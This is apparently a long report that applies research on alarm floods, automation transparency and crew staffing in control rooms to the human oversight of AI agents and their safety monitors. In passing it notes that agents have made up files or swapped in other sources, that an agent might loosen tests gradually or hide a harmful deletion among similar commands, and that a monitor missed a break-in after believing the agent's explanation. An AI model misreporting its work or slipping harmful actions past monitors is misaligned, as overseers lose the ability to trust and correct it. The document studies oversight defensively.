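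O'Hara and colleagues considered whether confounded features, badly chosen scenarios or poor measures had hidden larger effects, and rejected all three explanations. They did not discuss a more obvious problem, the number of crews. An experiment with six crews can detect only large differences, so this one is weak evidence that alarm reduction has no effect. To test their own explanation better, they proposed running some crews with no alarm system and others with only an alarm system, and repeating part of the study in an older control room.

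Someone reviewing flags is more like the operators in the EPRI experiment. The reviewer has not been watching the agent and often knows the session exists only because of the flag. The flag's design probably matters more to the reviewer than alarm design mattered to the crews at Halden.

### How many alarms a person can handle

Louisiana State University measured the limit directly, using a simulated oil pipeline. In the first study, described in Uhack's *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2010), 39 volunteers dealt with alarms at different rates. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that they were engineering and construction-management students, and that their response time was the same at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes but significantly longer at 20. According to Control Design's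 *The Keys to Operator Performance*, alarms were starting to queue at that rate. The students were faster when the alarms were grouped by priority instead of listed by time.

A follow-up study, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time, at rates of 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue formed. Response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes.

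If 30 alarms arrive in ten minutes and each takes about 26 seconds to handle, the operator has 780 seconds of work and only 600 seconds to do it. The operator can finish about 23 alarms, which leaves seven waiting. After an hour at that rate, about 42 are waiting. With 15 alarms in ten minutes at 19 seconds each, the operator is busy for 285 seconds, less than half the time. This calculation is rough because it assumes that people deal with one alarm at a time and that the 26 seconds include no waiting.

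The professionals kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by giving less time to low-priority ones, which made up 80 percent of alarms. When they repeated part of the students' test, they performed about as well as the students at ten alarms in ten minutes but were about twice as fast at 20. A manager who watches overseers only on quiet days therefore can't tell who will cope when alarms are frequent.

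### Recommended limits

Two sets of limits are widely used, one from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) and one from the International Society of Automation (ISA). Chemical Processing compares them with two surveys of real consoles, one by an industry consortium on abnormal situations and one by Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

| | Normal running, per ten minutes | During an upset, per ten minutes |
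| --- | --- | --- |
| EEMUA limits | Under 1 is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too many | Under 10 is manageable, over 20 is hard to cope with |
| ISA limits | 1 to 2 | Under 10 |
| Consortium survey of 37 consoles | 2.3 on average | Not given |
| Health and Safety Executive survey | 5 | Monthly peaks of 31 to 50 at most consoles |

The Louisiana researchers who wrote the article consider the EEMUA and ISA limits conservative. But their participants only had to answer alarms, while a real operator also adjusts equipment, talks to colleagues and keeps records. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, the 2015 journal version of the student study, recommends no more than one alarm a minute. The magazine *Chemical Engineering* treats that rate as the start of an alarm flood, which operators can manage only briefly and only if the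 alarms are simple.

These limits do not transfer directly to AI agents, because a flag usually takes longer to judge than a pipeline alarm. It is better to calculate a limit from the time each flag takes:

flags per hour = 60 minutes × share of time spent on flags ÷ minutes per flag

If a flag takes three minutes to review and reviewers spend half their time on flags, each reviewer can handle ten an hour, or 80 in an eight-hour day. This limit is per person, as in the process industries, where the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines the alarm rate as the number of alarms per operator in a given time.

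### How flags reach people

Flags reach people by different routes. OpenAI's reviewers get them after a session ends, while a user of Claude Code's auto mode may not be notified until several actions have been blocked. When Anthropic searched old records for further break-ins, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged records.

At 26 seconds each, one person would need about 66,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read 9.2 million records. At this scale a second AI system has to sort the flags, and people see only what it passes on.

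### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false flags when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Each day it will produce 9 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones.

- Real flags: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False flags: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
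- Share of flags that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9 percent, or one in 112

Although the monitor correctly classifies 99 percent of harmless actions, 99 percent of its flags are wrong because harmless actions are about 10,000 times as common as harmful ones. Over an eight-hour day, 1,009 flags amount to 21 every ten minutes. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 50 hours a day, far more than one reviewer can do.

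Catching more harmful actions does little to change this. A monitor that caught 99 percent of them would add about one correct flag a day. Cutting wrong flags from 1 percent of harmless actions to 0.1 percent would remove 900 a day. Auto mode's rate of 0.4 percent would produce about 400 wrong flags a day in this example.

A monitor that needs more evidence before flagging something usually misses more harm. O'Hara and colleagues describe an alarm system and its operator as a two-stage detector, and warn that the best setting for one stage may be bad for the two together. When false alarms are common, operators lose confidence in the alarms and want more proof before they act. An example with invented figures shows how people can catch more harm overall even when the monitor misses more of it.

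| | Sensitive monitor | Stricter monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful actions flagged per day | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False flags per day | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of real flags that reviewers recognize | 60% | 90% |
| Harmful actions caught per day | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The recognition rates decide the outcome, and a company can find its own only by measuring them.

### Grouping, ranking and checking again

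EPRI engineers replayed simulated emergencies from three plants and found that four kinds of simple rule reduced the number of alarm events. Removing alarms that always follow a reactor shutdown or the start of emergency cooling cut the number by 47 percent on average. Removing duplicate alarms from several sensors cut it by 13 percent, and removing milder alarms when a more severe one was on cut it by 7 percent. Short delays, which stop an alarm from flickering on and off, cut it by about 15 percent at the two plants where EPRI could test them. In one emergency, two flickering alarms produced about 300 of the 456 events. People who run AI monitors should likewise look first for a few rules that raise many unnecessary flags.

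The same rules did much less when a plant lost its outside power supply. All four together removed only 29 percent of events at one plant and 22 percent at another. This was mainly because the engineers had not written rules for electrical faults, and rules like these work best on alarm floods that engineers have anticipated.

Three common ways to reduce the load of AI flags on reviewers are grouping the flags, ranking them and running a second check. The table shows the effect of each one separately on the 1,009 flags. For grouping, the assumption is that there are 200 groups and a reviewer opens one flag at random from each. Six of the nine real flags are alone in their groups, and the other three are each in a group of 20. Ranking puts seven of the nine real flags in the top 100, and reviewers read only those 100. The second check passes on 95 percent of real flags and 5 percent of false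 ones.

| Method | Flags a person reads per day | Real flags among them | One real flag in every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,009 | 9 | 112 |
| Grouping | 200 | About 6 | 33 |
| Ranking | 100 | 7 | 14 |
| Second check | 59 | 8.6 | 7 |

Grouping similar flags can hide a harmful action among harmless ones. For example, an agent might delete 19 temporary folders and then delete a customer's records with an almost identical command. Each group should therefore show what differs between its actions, such as the folder each command touched, and a reviewer should open the one that stands out rather than one chosen at random.

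When flags are ranked, reviewers may never read the ones at the bottom, just as the pipeline operators gave less time to low-priority alarms. Reviewers can therefore miss harm that builds slowly. An agent that gradually loosens a program's tests produces a series of minor flags, none of which reaches the top 100. Raising a minor flag's rank each time it recurs would help. The score should also reflect how much damage an action could do, because a ranking based only on the monitor's confidence puts unfamiliar kinds of harm last.

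The second check has the best figures in the table, but they assume that it judges each flag well. If it reads the agent's own explanation, a convincing explanation can lead it to dismiss a real flag, which is how one of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 break-in. A second check is more useful if it looks at different evidence, such as the commands that ran and the files that changed. It still can't catch the harmful action that the monitor never flagged.

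Whichever method a company uses, reviewers should be able to open the flags that method removes. Operators in the EPRI study, like those at Halden, firmly opposed deleting alarms. EPRI also tried adding alarms unrelated to the main event, and all of them stayed on the shortened list, where operators found them more easily. Those demonstrations were informal, but a company could test an AI monitor the same way before relying on its filters.

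### Mistrusting flags and trusting verdicts

People may start to ignore flags if most of them are false. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000) reviews laboratory experiments by Bliss and colleagues on this "cry-wolf" effect. Participants had to interrupt a demanding task to answer alarms, and 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true, depending on the group. Most people answered about the same percentage of alarms as were true in their group. Nothing on the screen distinguished true alarms from false ones, so someone who answered only a quarter of all alarms presumably missed about three-quarters of the true ones.

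In a related experiment, people answered fewer alarms when mistakes on the main task had worse consequences for them. A developer who reviews flags between other jobs may do the same. Fewer than 1 percent of the flags in the example are real, which makes them far less reliable than any alarms Bliss and colleagues tested.

The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking. A reviewer shows this bias by accepting the monitor's output without examining the evidence, or by assuming that nothing is wrong because there is no flag.

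Suppose the second check labels flags as "probably harmful" or "probably harmless", and people read all of them. The "harmless" label is almost always right, so a reviewer soon learns that agreeing is quick and rarely causes trouble. This problem won't show up in accuracy figures or approval rates. In the example, someone who dismisses all 1,009 flags without reading them is right 99 percent of the time but misses every harmful case.

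Bliss and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, which was to give people gauges that showed whether each alarm was genuine. People with the gauges answered fewer alarms but were right more often. People who were told only how reliable the alarms were overall answered more alarms. A flag should therefore come with evidence that a reviewer can check, such as the command, what it changed and the instruction the agent was following. If the monitor's verdict is hidden until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, the reviewer can't simply agree with it, but they may still not read carefully. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command without having seen any verdict.

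### What silence means

The lack of a flag is good evidence that a single action is harmless, but poor evidence that a whole day was free of harmful actions. In the example, one action in 10,000 is harmful, compared with only one of the 98,991 actions without a flag, so an unflagged action is about ten times less likely to be harmful than an average action. The monitor still misses one harmful action a day on average, including on days when every flag turns out to be false.

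Random checks will rarely find an action that the monitor should have flagged but missed. Someone who reads 100 unflagged actions a day would see one about once every 2.7 years, and would still have to recognize it. The time is better spent on the monitor's known weak spots and on planted cases that show what it misses.

Silence may also mean that the monitor has stopped, that some agents are running outside it, or that somebody has changed a filter. The operators at Halden did not want crews to choose how much to reduce the alarms during a shift, because a colleague who assumed a different setting could misread the situation. An overseer's screen should show which filters are on, and only a few people should be able to change them.

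Some control-room alarm systems can also raise an alarm when something expected fails to happen, such as when the control rods do not all reach the bottom of the core soon after a shutdown. A separate program can check an AI monitor in a similar way. It can compare the number of actions the agents took with the number the monitor read, and alert someone if they differ. It can also send the monitor a harmless test case every hour that should be flagged, and raise an alarm if no flag comes back.

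## Showing what the automation is doing

A flag directs the overseer to one agent, but it doesn't show what that agent has been doing or what it has already changed. The overseer needs a display for that, and a good one might also reveal trouble that no flag covers. Designers call this aim transparency, though the word has two opposite meanings. But in the control-room experiment that most resembles watching an AI agent, crews who had more information about the automation got worse at noticing problems in the plant.

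### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

Engineers who work on remotely controlled robots call a system transparent when the operator doesn't notice it. If the controls respond without delay and the picture is good, the operator seems to handle the remote object directly. Human-factors researchers use the same word for automation whose workings an operator can observe, including what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call the first meaning "seeing-through" and the second "seeing-into". A supplier that advertises a transparent AI agent could mean either.

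Hiding automation from its users is sometimes right. Electronic stability control corrects a car's loss of grip, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers how. Boeing took the same approach with the 737 MAX, but pilots had to correct the hidden function when a sensor failed. Skraaning and colleagues found no guidance on when to hide automation. The two cases suggest that it should be hidden only if nobody will have to correct it, so AI agents, which people do have to correct, should not be hidden.

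Complete visibility isn't possible for AI agents that run on large neural networks either, because even their developers cannot follow everything inside them. Skraaning and colleagues describe a "translucent box", which gives operators a limited but useful view, as a middle ground between a glass box, whose workings operators can see in full, and a black box, which hides them. These agents can be translucent at best, so whoever designs the overseer's display has to choose what to show.

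### Three experiments with licensed crews

The closest evidence comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. In the first two, the automation consisted of many small devices, such as controllers and interlocks, that can affect the plant without the crew noticing. The transparent displays marked each device's activity next to the component it was acting on. Crews also had separate displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and messages about what the automation was doing.

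In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and started up a cold plant by itself. The crew watched and intervened when the automation was interrupted. With the ordinary displays, they had to infer its progress from the plant's readings. The transparent version added two displays to these, showing which part of the sequence the automation was executing, any alerts, the list of actions to take, and what it had done so far.

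| Measure | Small devices (first and second experiments) | Whole procedures (third experiment) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Noticing deviations in the plant and verifying information | Better | Worse |
| Reaching operating goals | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first, higher in the second | No difference |

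These results come from the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, which reports their direction but not their size, so the benefits in the first two experiments could be large or slight.

Telling operators why equipment failed may help. In the second experiment, operators rated their own awareness higher when messages explained both what equipment had failed and why. In the first, messages that named the failed equipment without giving a cause made no difference. However, van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire used for these ratings may measure confidence more than knowledge.

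### Why the third experiment came out differently

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews struggled to monitor the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention. The crews may have put in the same effort but spent time on the new displays that they would otherwise have spent checking the plant. This is more likely than simple overload, because their workload ratings did not rise. Something similar may have happened to the students in Qing and colleagues' experiment, who probably lost awareness because they concentrated on one of four screens.

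If the location of the displays was the problem, the same information might have helped inside the plant diagrams. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it. Crews in the first two experiments also had some separate displays, although they could get the main points from the marks beside each component.

The information may also have been less useful. A controller that regulates the water level in a tank has one job, so operators can understand its activity when it is shown beside the level reading. A program that starts a whole plant acts on many systems, and a list of its completed steps shows little about how the plant responded. A crew that sees a step marked as complete may not check whether the valve moved. The valve light at Three Mile Island caused the same confusion between a command and its result.

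The crews' role also differed. In the third experiment they spent more of their time watching, though they still had to intervene. In the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency helped most clearly when people judged the automation's proposals, and it usually helped those who supervised the automation and took over when necessary. The results were unclear for people who only monitored it, partly because few of those experiments measured their performance.

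Settling the matter would require comparing crews who see the same agent information inside the plant diagrams with crews who see it on separate displays. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle to agents, which seems justified. Their procedure automation followed steps that people had written in advance, whereas an AI agent chooses its own. An AI agent's messages also scroll past in a separate window, which shows information about the agent rather than the files or accounts it is changing. Until someone tests such a window, its designer should expect a result closer to that of the third experiment than to those of the first two.

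### The three-level model of agent transparency

Eight of the 17 experiments in the review used Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, a model that Chen and colleagues developed for the US Army in 2014. It divides what a display might show about an agent into three levels, which *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarizes. The last column of the table below applies each level to an AI agent that is moving a database.

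| Level | Information | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Goals, intentions and proposed actions | The agent will copy the customer table to the new server tonight |
| 2 | Reasoning behind them | Fewer customers use the site at night |
| 3 | Expected outcome and uncertainty | The site will be slow for about 20 minutes, or longer if the table has grown |

The levels roughly match the three parts of situation awareness. In experiments, each higher level usually includes the information from the levels below.

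Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests published by 2020 and found the evidence unconvincing. More information sometimes improved performance, but performance did not rise steadily from one level to the next. Effects on workload were weak or appeared in only part of a questionnaire. Few of the experiments measured situation awareness, and those that did found small gains or none. The experiments are hard to compare because designers assigned similar information to different levels.

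A later experiment had more favourable results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each made 200 choices between two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. A computer recommended one and was right 75 percent of the time. For half the choices, the display showed only how the computer weighed travel time, fuel use and the chance of discovery. For the rest, it also showed how the computer had reached its recommendation and how conditions such as rain would affect each vehicle. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work easier.

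Overseers can become more accurate overall and still miss more of the automation's errors. In two earlier experiments that the same article reviews, transparency helped people accept good advice more than it helped them reject bad advice. In a third, people rejected less of the bad advice when they had more information. The invented figures below show how this can happen with 100 recommendations, 25 of which are wrong.

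| | Less information | More information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good recommendations accepted | 60 of 75 | 70 of 75 |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 15 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 83% |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 10 | 12 |

An overseer's job is to catch an agent's bad proposals. If only one proposal in 1,000 were bad, overall accuracy would depend almost entirely on how often the overseer accepted good ones. Anyone testing a display for AI agents should therefore report separately how often overseers accept good proposals and how often they reject bad ones.

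### Adding confidence scores and reminders

An agent could also show how confident it is in each step, so that overseers know when to check more carefully. The 2024 experiment tested this by labelling each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Students rejected more bad advice when confidence was low, but they also rejected more good advice, and overall the labels made no difference. *Transparent systems, opaque results* likewise found no benefit from showing confidence estimates alongside a computer's recommendations.

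In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust in the computer was inappropriate received a message asking them to take their time and check the display. The message did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but fuller information about the advice did.

The wording of explanations may matter more. In *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, Daronnat (2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. This slightly favours telling an AI agent's overseer "the agent deleted 40 files from the archive folder" rather than "approve this cleanup". Letting people adjust the amount of information seems less useful. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who chose their own level of transparency were no more accurate than people with a fixed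 level.

In all of these experiments on advice, people made decisions about recommendations in front of them, but someone watching ten agents first has to notice which one needs a decision.

### Seeing the whole plant at once

In older control rooms, the gauges for the whole plant were always in view on wall panels. When plants replaced the panels with computer workstations, operators could see fewer systems at a time and less of what their colleagues were doing, so designers added large overview displays. Someone overseeing ten agents in ten windows has much the same difficulty keeping track of them all.

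In *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays*, Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald (2024) tested two overview displays with 25 licensed operators. Working alone, each operator answered up to 30 questions about the simulated plant, such as what the total flow of emergency feedwater was. They used only the workstation displays, only the overview, or both.

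| | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | 12 | 13 |
| Overview | One large picture that matched the workstations | Eight tiles with different colour codes |
| Correct answers | 90% | 86% |
| Average time per answer | 9.0 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| Effect of having the overview | None | None that was statistically significant |

In the second study, accuracy was lowest when operators had both kinds of display. Fernandes and colleagues think clashing colours and styles caused this, and recommend consistent designs. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The drop in accuracy could be chance, and the slower answers in the second study have a simpler explanation. Some of the operators came from boiling-water plants but were working with a simulated pressurized-water plant, and they took about 20 seconds per answer. The others took about 10 seconds, close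 to the average in the first study.

The test also removed what may be the main advantage of an overview, which is that operators don't have to search through screens. The researchers had opened all the necessary displays beforehand and told operators not to touch them. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, operators answered questions faster when they had a large overview. Neither the test nor the earlier work shows whether an overview helps people notice a change they haven't been asked about.

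### Showing the limits a process must obey

Lau and colleagues tested that kind of noticing with ecological displays, which show the physical constraints on a process as well as its individual readings. One compares the mass and energy flowing into part of the plant with what flows out. If water goes in but doesn't come out, there must be a leak, a build-up or a faulty sensor, even if nobody foresaw the fault.

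Lau and colleagues compared ecological displays with a computerized copy of the old panels and an improved version that added small trend graphs and other graphics. Six licensed crews each worked through six scenarios on a simulated boiling-water reactor. The plant's procedures covered the faults in three scenarios but could not resolve the unfamiliar faults in the other three. In each scenario, crews monitored the plant for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then dealt with the fault for 30 to 40 minutes. Only the turbine side had ecological displays, so only the turbine operators were scored. An expert gave them points for actions that specialists had chosen in advance, and the researchers adjusted the scores for workload.

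The ecological displays made a marked difference only in monitoring for an unfamiliar fault before the first alarm. The combination of display, type of fault and phase accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores (F(2,9) = 6.08, p = 0.02). Display had no significant effect on performance overall.

The benefit appeared before the first alarm, which is when an overseer would need help if an AI monitor had missed something. But the researchers had expected ecological displays to help with unfamiliar faults throughout, and they found no benefit once alarms had sounded. With six crews, the result in one situation could partly be luck. The expert also scored the operators live and could presumably see which displays they had. The result is a good reason to try the idea with AI agents, but it doesn't show that the idea will work.

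An agent's work has no law like the conservation of mass, but some of it has to add up in a similar way:

expected records = records at the start + records added − records removed as instructed

Suppose a company asks an agent to merge duplicate entries in a database of 12,000 customers. The merging tool logs 300 merges, each of which removes one entry, so 11,700 should remain. If the database contains only 11,200, the overseer can see that another 500 entries have been removed without knowing how it happened. Similar checks could compare payments with approved invoices, or the number of tests a program has before and after an agent works on it. They would miss changes to the contents that leave the totals correct.

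### What an agent reports and what its actions leave behind

The agent in this example could truthfully write "I merged 300 duplicate customers" even though the company had lost 500 records. A command log is more independent than the agent's own account if other software writes it and the agent cannot edit it. But the log shows only what the agent tried to do, so the overseer also needs a record from the affected database, account or folder to see what changed.

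A summary can also leave out a failure, such as a missing file, and an overseer shouldn't have to depend on the agent to learn of it. When an agent tries to open a file that isn't there, the software that runs its commands receives an error and can show it to the overseer. The software can also show what the agent did next, which matters because agents have substituted other sources for unavailable ones or made up files, according to research cited by Mitchell and colleagues.

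Samir Passi, a co-author of that paper, argues in separate work that the current approach to transparency in AI agents is incompatible with effective oversight. Mitchell and colleagues say developers build agents to show their processing in the agents' own terms, when the display should start from what a person needs to understand. An overseer may get pages of reasoning and lists of tools and still not be able to tell why the agent changed its plan. Mitchell and colleagues want people to be able to see what is happening without relying on the agent.

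Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the opposing view, that this is a problem of tools which better explanations and fuller logs will solve. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, increase misplaced trust, and fix an idea in people's minds before they have looked for themselves. They also doubt that any display can make up for tiredness or lack of expertise.

The simulator results support a narrower version of Passi's argument. Transparency helped crews when displays showed the activity of many small devices next to the equipment those devices controlled, but it did not help when displays described an agent's progress through its own procedure. The problem may therefore be what current agents display and where, rather than transparency itself.

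The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping. Mythos 5's reasoning included the possibility that publishing its package might be a real attack, which would have given a reviewer good reason to look further, whatever conclusion it reached afterwards. An agent's reasoning can justify an investigation, but overseers need independent records before they decide that nothing is wrong.

### One screen for ten agents

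Suppose one person at a software company watches ten agents. The screen gives each agent one row, always in the same position. Four of the ten rows might look like this, with invented contents:

| Agent and task | Changes so far | Limit or expected total | Failed or refused steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Repair the login page | 6 files | Up to 20 files, all in the login folder | None |
| 2. Merge duplicate customers | 11,200 records remain | **11,700 expected** | None |
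| 3. Write the June sales report | 1 file | 1 file, no messages | **June sales file missing; opened May's instead** |
| 4. Update the user guide | 12 files | Up to 40 files | None |

In the last three columns, the changes come from the files and databases, the limits from the task's settings, and the failed steps from the software that runs the commands, so none of this information comes from the agents' own reports. Bold type marks a total that doesn't add up or a failed step after which the agent tried another route. The overseer should look at agents 2 and 3 first, even if both report that they finished successfully.

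Selecting a row opens a second panel that shows the affected files or records before and after each change, beside the command that made it. For agent 3, the panel would show the error from the missing June file above the command that opened the May file. It would use the same colours and symbols as the main screen. The agent's summary opens only after the overseer has written a sentence about what happened.

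| Element | Evidence for it | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All agents in fixed positions on one screen | Operators answered faster with an overview in earlier work that Fernandes and colleagues cite | Weak, because their own two studies found no significant effect |
| Changes beside limits and expected totals | Lau and colleagues found better monitoring for unfamiliar faults | One situation in an experiment with six crews |
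| Commands beside the changes they made, with no separate feed of agent activity | Skraaning and Jamieson found benefits from marks beside components, and worse detection with separate agent displays | Licensed crews, but the experiments also differed in other ways |
| The cause of each failed step | Awareness rose in Skraaning and Jamieson's second experiment when messages gave the cause | Moderate at best, because operators rated themselves |
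| The agent's summary last | Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can shape a person's judgement | An argument drawn from research on other AI systems |
| No confidence score | *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* and *Transparent systems, opaque results* found no benefit | Two experiments on judging recommendations, not on watching agents |
| The same amount of detail for every overseer | Tatasciore and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from letting people choose | Limited, because the work concerned automated advice |

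The Halden alarm experiment gives some further support for fixed positions, since operators liked recognizing alarms by where they appeared. The separate panel is a compromise because it draws attention away from the other nine agents, much as the extra displays may have drawn crews' attention away from the plant. The main screen should therefore stay visible beside the panel.

Setting the limits takes work because someone has to decide before each task what the agent may change and which totals should match. Limits that are too loose will reveal little, and limits that are too tight will fill the screen with bold type. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already did some of this work when they listed things an agent must never delete.

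The screen would also not show harm from actions that stay within every limit. If agent 4 writes the wrong safety instruction in the user guide, its row looks normal because it has changed a permitted file in a permitted folder. The overseer can find the mistake only by opening the guide and knowing what the instruction should be.

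## Deciding how many people watch and in what roles

An overseer who is busy with one agent can miss a warning about another, even on a well-designed screen. A second person would help, but people also assume that somebody else has checked. The US nuclear regulator has set minimum crew sizes for reactors since 1983 and later helped test whether smaller crews could cope with accidents. The results depended on which control room the crews used.

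### The Loviisa and Halden experiment

Designers of new reactors expected to run them with fewer operators, because gravity and natural circulation would do some of the work of pumps and valves, but none had cited a test of a smaller crew. Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau (2000), in *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors*, tested the idea with eight crews from Loviisa, the Finnish plant whose operators also took part in the Halden alarm experiment.

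Four crews used the plant's own training simulator, which stood in for a conventional control room. The other four went to Halden and sat at computer workstations around a shared overview display, as they might in an advanced plant. Two crews in each room had four members: a supervisor, a reactor operator, a turbine operator and another licensed operator who helped where needed. The smaller crews in the conventional room had three members and no helper. Those in the advanced room had two, one of whom was both supervisor and operator.

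Every crew dealt with the same five accidents, each lasting from 1 to 2.5 hours. One began with a fire in the turbine hall, followed by a burst tube in a steam generator and a stuck relief valve. In another, a coolant leak also damaged instruments, which made the leak hard to find. The others were a total loss of feedwater, a loss of outside power and an overfilled steam generator. The researchers froze the simulator four or five times per accident. At each pause, operators answered 18 questions about whether readings had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and what they would do next.

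| Measure | Conventional room | Advanced room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Situation awareness | Higher in crews of four than in crews of three | Higher in crews of two than in crews of four |
| Experts' rating of the crew | Higher in crews of four | Slightly higher in crews of two, but not significantly |
| Teamwork | Somewhat better in crews of four | About the same |
| Workload | Higher in crews of three before the fault and just after it | No significant difference |

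Crew size alone made no difference to situation awareness (F(1,86) = 0.40), but the combination of crew size and room made a large difference (F(1,86) = 25.23, p < 0.001). Crews of four in the conventional room and crews of two in the advanced room understood what the plant was doing about equally well, and better than the other crews.

Large and small crews did equally well at the urgent tasks that bring an accident under control, but the small crews did worse at the later work of cooling the plant and keeping it stable (p < 0.02). Hallbert and colleagues think the small crews ran short of time and dropped tasks that seemed less critical.

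Most of the extra workload in small crews fell on the supervisor. Supervisors who also worked as operators reported more workload than anyone else in the study, although their two-person crews received the best ratings from the experts. These supervisors worried about losing their overview of the plant while operating it themselves, and about having to phone the authorities at the same time. They also disliked being left alone in the control room when their colleague went to check something in the plant.

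### How far to trust the result

With eight crews and four combinations of room and crew size, each combination had only two crews. One unusually good or bad crew could have produced much of the difference.

The statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 86 in F(1,86) reflects how much of the data was treated as independent. With eight crews, the figure could be that high only if each operator's scores in each accident were counted separately, but scores from the same crew are likely to be similar.

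Hallbert and colleagues also accepted results up to p = 0.20 in follow-up comparisons. At that threshold, when no real difference exists, one comparison in five will still appear to show one. They chose this threshold because, with so few crews, they were more likely to miss a real effect than to find a false one. The main result on awareness doesn't depend on the lenient threshold, but some details do, including the difference in teamwork between crews of three and four.

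The rooms differed in much more than their displays. In the advanced plant, some safety systems started automatically, and the steam generators took about twice as long to boil dry after a loss of feedwater. Crews knew the conventional room from their ordinary training but had only two and a half days to learn the advanced one. These differences make it hard to say why crews generally did better in the advanced room. They matter less for comparisons between crew sizes within one room.

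Crews of four did unexpectedly badly in the advanced room, where their awareness at its lowest was only slightly better than guessing. Hallbert and colleagues suggest that the room suited a smaller crew because its designers had planned for one. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. For oversight of AI agents, the experiment is a good reason to test a team with the tools it will actually use, but it gives little support for any particular team size.

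### Computerized procedures and crew roles

New tools can also change what each person in a crew does. For *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces*, Roth and O'Hara (2002) studied crews from Beznau, a Swiss plant that had added computerized emergency procedures, a new alarm system and graphic displays to its old control room. They observed the crews during their first simulator training with the new systems and then interviewed them.

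With paper procedures, the supervisor reads out a step, asks an operator for the relevant reading and waits for the answer. The computerized version showed the readings directly to the supervisor, which left the operators with spare time, so the company that ran the plant changed their roles. Immediately after a reactor shutdown, the supervisor works through the procedure while the operators assess the plant separately, using the alarms and displays.

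Computerized procedures give the crew two views of the plant from different sources, so one person may catch another's mistake. But paper procedures had forced the crew to talk, and with the computer a supervisor could get through many steps without speaking to anyone. Less talk isn't necessarily worse, because good teams sometimes say less and choose better what to pass on. Roth and O'Hara found that the new systems reduced workload and that crews liked them. They describe cases in which crews correctly overruled the computer's path through the procedures, and another case in which the outcome depended on good communication. They did not compare these crews with similar crews using paper, so we can't tell from their study whether the new roles made crews more reliable.

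Teams that oversee AI agents may lose the same kind of conversation. If an AI monitor sends the team leader a summary of every flag, the leader has little reason to ask the reviewers what they see. Short discussions at fixed times would replace some of the lost conversation. Each reviewer could mention anything that seemed odd but did not justify action, since another reviewer may have seen something similar.

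### One person watching several units

Most designers of small modular reactors intend to run several from one control room. The American company NuScale proposes up to 12, according to *Human Performance in Operation of Small Modular Reactors* (Blackett, Eitrheim and colleagues, 2022). Most conventional control rooms serve one or two reactors, though Canadian plants have run as many as four from one room.

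A 2018 Halden paper described the likely problems with having one person watch several units. Operators may get bored during long quiet periods and then have to deal with failures on several units at once. They also have to switch between units, and between watching and acting, while being interrupted. In 2019 Halden researchers reviewed experience from Canadian reactors, hydropower, air traffic control and oil installations. They concluded that the risk of this arrangement depends on how complex each unit is, how the units differ and depend on each other, and how often people need to step in.

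Halden then installed three copies of a small-reactor simulator and ran a first study. The simulator was built for teaching and had no alarm sound, and Blackett and colleagues acknowledge its limits as a research tool. In 2022 they still listed minimum staffing as an open question, so the Halden work does not yet show how many units one person can safely handle.

A simple calculation shows why the need to step in matters so much. Suppose each AI agent needs help for three minutes in every hour, at random times. At any moment, the chance that a given agent needs help is 5 percent. While the overseer is helping one of n agents, the chance that at least one other needs help too is:

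1 − 0.95^(n − 1)

| Agents per overseer | Share of the overseer's time spent helping | Chance that another agent needs help at the same time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 15% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 37% |
| 20 | 100% | 62% |

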